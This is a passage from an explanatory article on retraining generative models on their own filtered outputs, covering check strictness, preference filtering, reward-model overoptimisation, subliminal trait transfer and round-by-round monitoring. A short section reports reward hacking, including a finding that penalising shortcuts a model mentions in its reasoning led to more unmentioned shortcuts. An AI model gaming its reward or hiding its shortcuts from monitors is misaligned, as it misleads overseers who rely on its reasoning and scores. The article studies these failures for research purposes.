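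A stricter check brings the estimate to the same value sooner. With a range of 170 to 180 cm, the gain falls to 0.08, and the estimate is close to 175 cm after a round or two. A check with only one limit gives the estimate no midpoint to settle at. If it rejects only heights above 190 cm, the average keeps falling indefinitely. Similarly, a judge that marks answers down for being too short, but never for being too long, could make answers keep getting longer.

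Filtering can still help at first because it reduces the random error from the original sample. Suppose the check's midpoint is only 1 cm too high, at 171 cm, its range is as wide as before, and the generator learned from 200 measured people. The generator's typical error starts at 0.71 cm. Under Yi and colleagues' formula, one round with plenty of synthetic data cuts the random part to 0.39 cm and adds 0.45 cm of bias, for a combined error of 0.59 cm. A second round raises the error to about 0.73 cm, and in the long run it reaches 1 cm. This developer should stop after one round. A developer who had measured only 20 people would start with a typical error of 2.2 cm, and would end up with a smaller error than that however long the loop ran.

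### Forty rounds on handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues then tried the loop on an image generator, which they first trained on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. A second network scored how real each generated image looked, and the generator retrained on the top 10% of images for each digit. They selected separately for each digit because digits that are easy to draw would otherwise have dominated the data.

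FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. After 40 rounds, the best filtered model scored 21.17. The same kind of model trained on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.56, while unfiltered retraining severely degraded the images.

The generator that started from 500 images got most of the benefit of 60,000 because the checking network had trained on all 60,000, and its choices passed some of that information to the generator. With checks trained on fewer real digits, the improvement stopped early or reversed. When the generator started from all 60,000, the strong check prevented collapse but no longer improved the images.

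A second measure, the negative ELBO, indicates roughly how badly a model accounts for real digits it has not seen, so lower is again better. In a 50-round version of the experiment, it improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened while FID kept improving. It ended at about 111, compared with 92 for the model trained on all the real data. Yi and colleagues explain that their check emphasises how real an image looks, and note that it disproportionately rejected the harder kinds of digit. The generator was therefore probably producing sharper images of a narrower range of handwriting.

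Their news summariser levelled off too, even though its check compared each summary with one a person had written. All these experiments used a fixed rule for accepting outputs, and Yi and colleagues leave it to future work to study checks that adapt to the generator.

### How strict the check should be

The strictness of the check and the randomness of the generator's outputs both affect how much the generator can learn from each round, though strictness doesn't change where the height loop ends. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100, the generator's answers centre on 90, and the check accepts anything within 5 of the correct answer.

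| Standard deviation of the answers | Answers accepted | Average accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 0.6% | 95.6 |
| 10 | 24% | 99.2 |
| 100 | 4% | 100.0 |

With no randomness, the generator outputs 90 every time and the check rejects everything. Loosening the tolerance to 10 would let 90 through, but the generator would only learn to keep outputting 90. Some randomness produces a few answers near the truth, which the check can pick out. Too much randomness makes acceptable answers rare again.

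Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyze the effect of the threshold in linear regression, using a check that measures errors exactly. When the threshold is small compared with the randomness, and enough outputs still pass, the squared error that the new model inherits from the old one scales with the fourth power of the ratio of threshold to randomness. Halving the threshold then cuts this inherited error about sixteenfold, but also roughly halves the number of accepted examples.

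Their analysis gives two reasons why a stricter check can make the new model worse. First, if the generator's errors are larger than its randomness, the check mostly accepts questions that the generator already answers well, so the data contains little about its mistakes. Second, in *partial fine-tuning*, a developer updates only some of a model's weights to save computing power. Errors in the frozen weights distort the fit of the updated ones, and a strict check leaves fewer examples to average out the distortion. As the threshold tightens, the new model's error first falls and then rises.

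Sheen and Zhou also ran an experiment on real data, in which a model predicted how similar people would rate two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. They tried 11 thresholds from about 0.04 to 3.8. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest test error, whether they updated all or half of the weights in the final prediction layer. An intermediate amount of randomness also gave the lowest error. When every run had the same number of accepted examples, a strict threshold did best. Strict thresholds therefore probably did worse in the original runs largely because they discarded data, although Sheen and Zhou caution that noise in people's ratings may have affected the results.

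A developer who can generate more outputs should usually do so before loosening the check. Otherwise, it makes sense to train briefly at three or four thresholds and compare the models on trusted questions. A loose threshold also slows error reduction over many rounds. Sheen and Zhou prove that, with an exact check, removing a fixed fraction of the initial error takes a number of rounds at least proportional to the square of the ratio of the threshold to the randomness. A threshold ten times as large as the randomness could therefore take something like a hundred rounds.

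### How filtering by preference removes variety

A filter can do harm even if every output it accepts is good. Image services such as Midjourney often show four pictures for each request and let the user pick one. Some of the chosen pictures circulate and end up in datasets for training new models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens if models keep retraining on such choices.

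Suppose half of a model's landscapes are sunsets and half are forests, and users prefer a sunset in 52.5% of direct comparisons, or odds of about 1.105 to 1. If users choose among many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a sunset by 1.105, so after 50 rounds there are nearly 150 sunsets for every forest. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average preference score rises to the highest level the first model could reach, while the variation in scores falls to zero. With many candidates, *t* rounds have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with *t* times as much pressure towards preferred outputs.

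They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by generating 50,000 images a round and keeping 2,500. When the filter favoured images that a classifier labelled as airplanes, the model produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the filter favoured images on which the classifier was confident, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the class shares became steadily more unequal. Mixing two parts real images with one part filtered images kept the shares roughly even, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

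The users' tastes may also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model users whose preferences drift towards whatever the model shows them, much as Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted towards their classifier. Any kind of output can take over without real data if it has a large enough lead in both the model and the users' preferences. If every round includes a large enough share of reference data, the loop reaches the same outcome wherever it starts.

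Real data is only a limited defence when some of the people selecting the training data are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not offset selections designed to mislead the model.

### Weak outside data for the questions a model fails

Filtering for correctness narrows the data too, since questions that the model never solves contribute nothing. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, show that a poor outside source can fill this gap if the developer sends it the right questions. Their method has four steps:

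1. The model answers each question several times, and a check keeps the correct answers.
2. The questions with no correct answer go to an outside source, such as a person.
3. The source's answers enter the training data unchecked, alongside the model's correct ones.
4. The model trains on the mixture, and the next round begins.

The loop can work even if the source is wrong most of the time, because the check keeps wrong answers out of the training data. Once the source gets a question right, the model begins to reproduce that answer, which passes the check and enters the data again in later rounds. If the source is right on at least 10% of any set of questions it receives, the set of failed questions shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so at most about a tenth of them remain after 22 rounds. The proof assumes an exact check and a model that fits its training data perfectly.

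Amin and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 7,000 school mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 21.9% |
| Five rounds on the model's own answers, unchecked | 15.3% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% |
| Five rounds on checked answers only | 37.1% |
| Checked answers plus weak answers to random questions | 42.0% |
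| Checked answers plus weak answers to failed questions | 44.6% |

Most of the gain over filtering alone came from adding extra answers, and a smaller part came from aiming them at the questions the model had failed. The "outside source" was another copy of the untrained Gemma model, with a fixed number of attempts to divide among the questions it received. When any attempts at a question were correct, the experiment used those. The new information therefore came from the answer key, and the method worked largely by making more attempts at the questions the model had failed. On a set of 374 programming problems, the extra data raised scores on the training problems but made no clear difference on new ones.

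### How far to optimise against a check

Reinforcement learning exploits a check's weaknesses much more than filtering does, because each update moves the model towards outputs that scored well in the previous round. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the damage. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the small and large models.

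The small model's score kept rising. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against the model's distance from its starting point, measured by the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. When the developer simply generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true gain follows

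true gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve with the same rise and fall.

Random noise in the check cannot explain the fall. If half the variation in its score is independent, normally distributed noise, a 2-point rise in the score brings an average true gain of 1 point, and that average never turns negative. The decline must come from more structured errors, which the model finds as it moves away from the outputs on which the check was accurate. More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the problem. A KL divergence penalty mostly had the same effect as stopping earlier.

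Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of human feedback allows a developer to go. In their model, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The permitted distance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log *M* from 9.2 to 13.8, so the model can move about half as far again and gain about 22% more. The formula fitted experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion weights closely, although a larger model again stood in for people.

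In *reward hacking*, a model raises its score without doing what the check was meant to measure. If training penalises the signs of reward hacking, it can reward the model for hiding them, and they then stop being useful as warnings. Google reported in October 2026 that when training penalised the shortcuts a model discussed in its written reasoning, shortcuts that it did not mention became more common.

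### Traits that a content filter misses

A check that reads every output can still let through a trait that no single output contains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed one language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, which included no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

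Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a Gemma model. Researchers still dispute how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Even a narrow version of the effect matters in a feedback loop, because each model learns from the outputs of the one before it. Every solution that a mathematics filter accepts could be correct and still pass on an unrelated habit of the model that wrote it. If the trait is invisible in the data, inspecting the data more closely won't help. The developer has to test the trained model on subjects that the loop wasn't meant to change.

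### What to measure after each round

The most important measurement is accuracy on a *held-out set*, questions with trusted answers that neither training nor the filter ever uses. The other measurements help explain or predict changes in that accuracy.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the held-out set | No gain for several rounds, or a fall | The loop has reached the check's own estimate, or retraining adds as many errors as the check removes |
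| The check's pass rate on held-out questions, minus true accuracy | The gap widens | The generator produces more wrong outputs that the check accepts |
| Variety, such as the number of different methods or answers per question | It falls faster than errors do | The filter favours a few kinds of output |
| Accuracy on each rare type of case | One type gets worse while the average improves | Selection favours common or easy questions |
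| KL divergence from the starting model | It grows while held-out accuracy stays flat | Further training serves only the check's score |
| Answers to unrelated questions | They change | A trait has passed through the filter |

The gap between pass rate and accuracy needs a baseline, because even a good check produces some gap. A check that keeps 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones will pass 72.5% of the outputs of a model that is 70% accurate. If the check later passes 84.5% while accuracy is still 70%, it is probably keeping about 60% of the wrong outputs. Repeating the audit of keep rates would confirm this.

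Small changes in accuracy are easier to detect by comparing two models question by question. Suppose that on 1,000 held-out questions the new model gets 60 wrong that the old one got right, and 40 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss is 20 questions, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 10, so the drop deserves attention. Comparing only the totals, say 80% and 78%, would make the drop look like noise.

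Rare cases need their own question sets. In a held-out set of 1,000 questions, a subject that makes up 1% has only ten, and a model that forgot it completely would lose at most one percentage point overall. Variety is harder to interpret, because outputs also become less varied as mistakes disappear. It helps to measure variety only among correct outputs, such as the number of distinct valid proofs or the range of styles in acceptable summaries.

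KL divergence is useful for comparing rounds of the same loop, but not for comparing different training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than picking the best of several answers to get a similar improvement.

A developer who picks the best of forty rounds by held-out accuracy is selecting on the held-out set, so the winner's score on that set will be somewhat too high. A second held-out set, used once at the end, gives a fairer estimate.

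### When to stop, replace the check or go back

The numbers in any stopping rule are a matter of judgement, but the developer should fix them before the first round so that a good score can't influence the choice. A reasonable rule is to stop after three rounds without a clear gain in held-out accuracy and keep the model from the best round, which may not be the latest. In the height example with 200 people, the developer would keep the model from round one. If each round is expensive, it is reasonable to stop after fewer than three rounds without a gain.

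Accuracy can plateau before the loop has reached its limit. The model may have learned all it can from the current questions, while the check could still correct its errors on others. Before stopping, the developer can run one round with new, harder questions, or send the failed ones to an outside source, as Amin and colleagues did. If accuracy rises, the check can still improve the model.

If the gap widens, the developer should switch to a check that draws on different information, because tightening the old one may only bring the loop to the same wrong answer sooner. The loop should also restart from a model saved before the gap opened, since the current generator has already adapted to the old check's weaknesses. If no better check is available, the developer can return to the earlier model and stop the loop.

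A developer also has reason to return to an earlier model when the current one has lost variety or rare cases, or has developed new, unrelated traits. A new check can only choose among outputs the generator still produces, so it cannot restore what the generator has lost. The developer also has to remove the synthetic data from the faulty rounds, or the next model will learn the same fault from it. Both steps are possible only if the developer has kept every round's model and data, labelled by round and by the check that accepted them.
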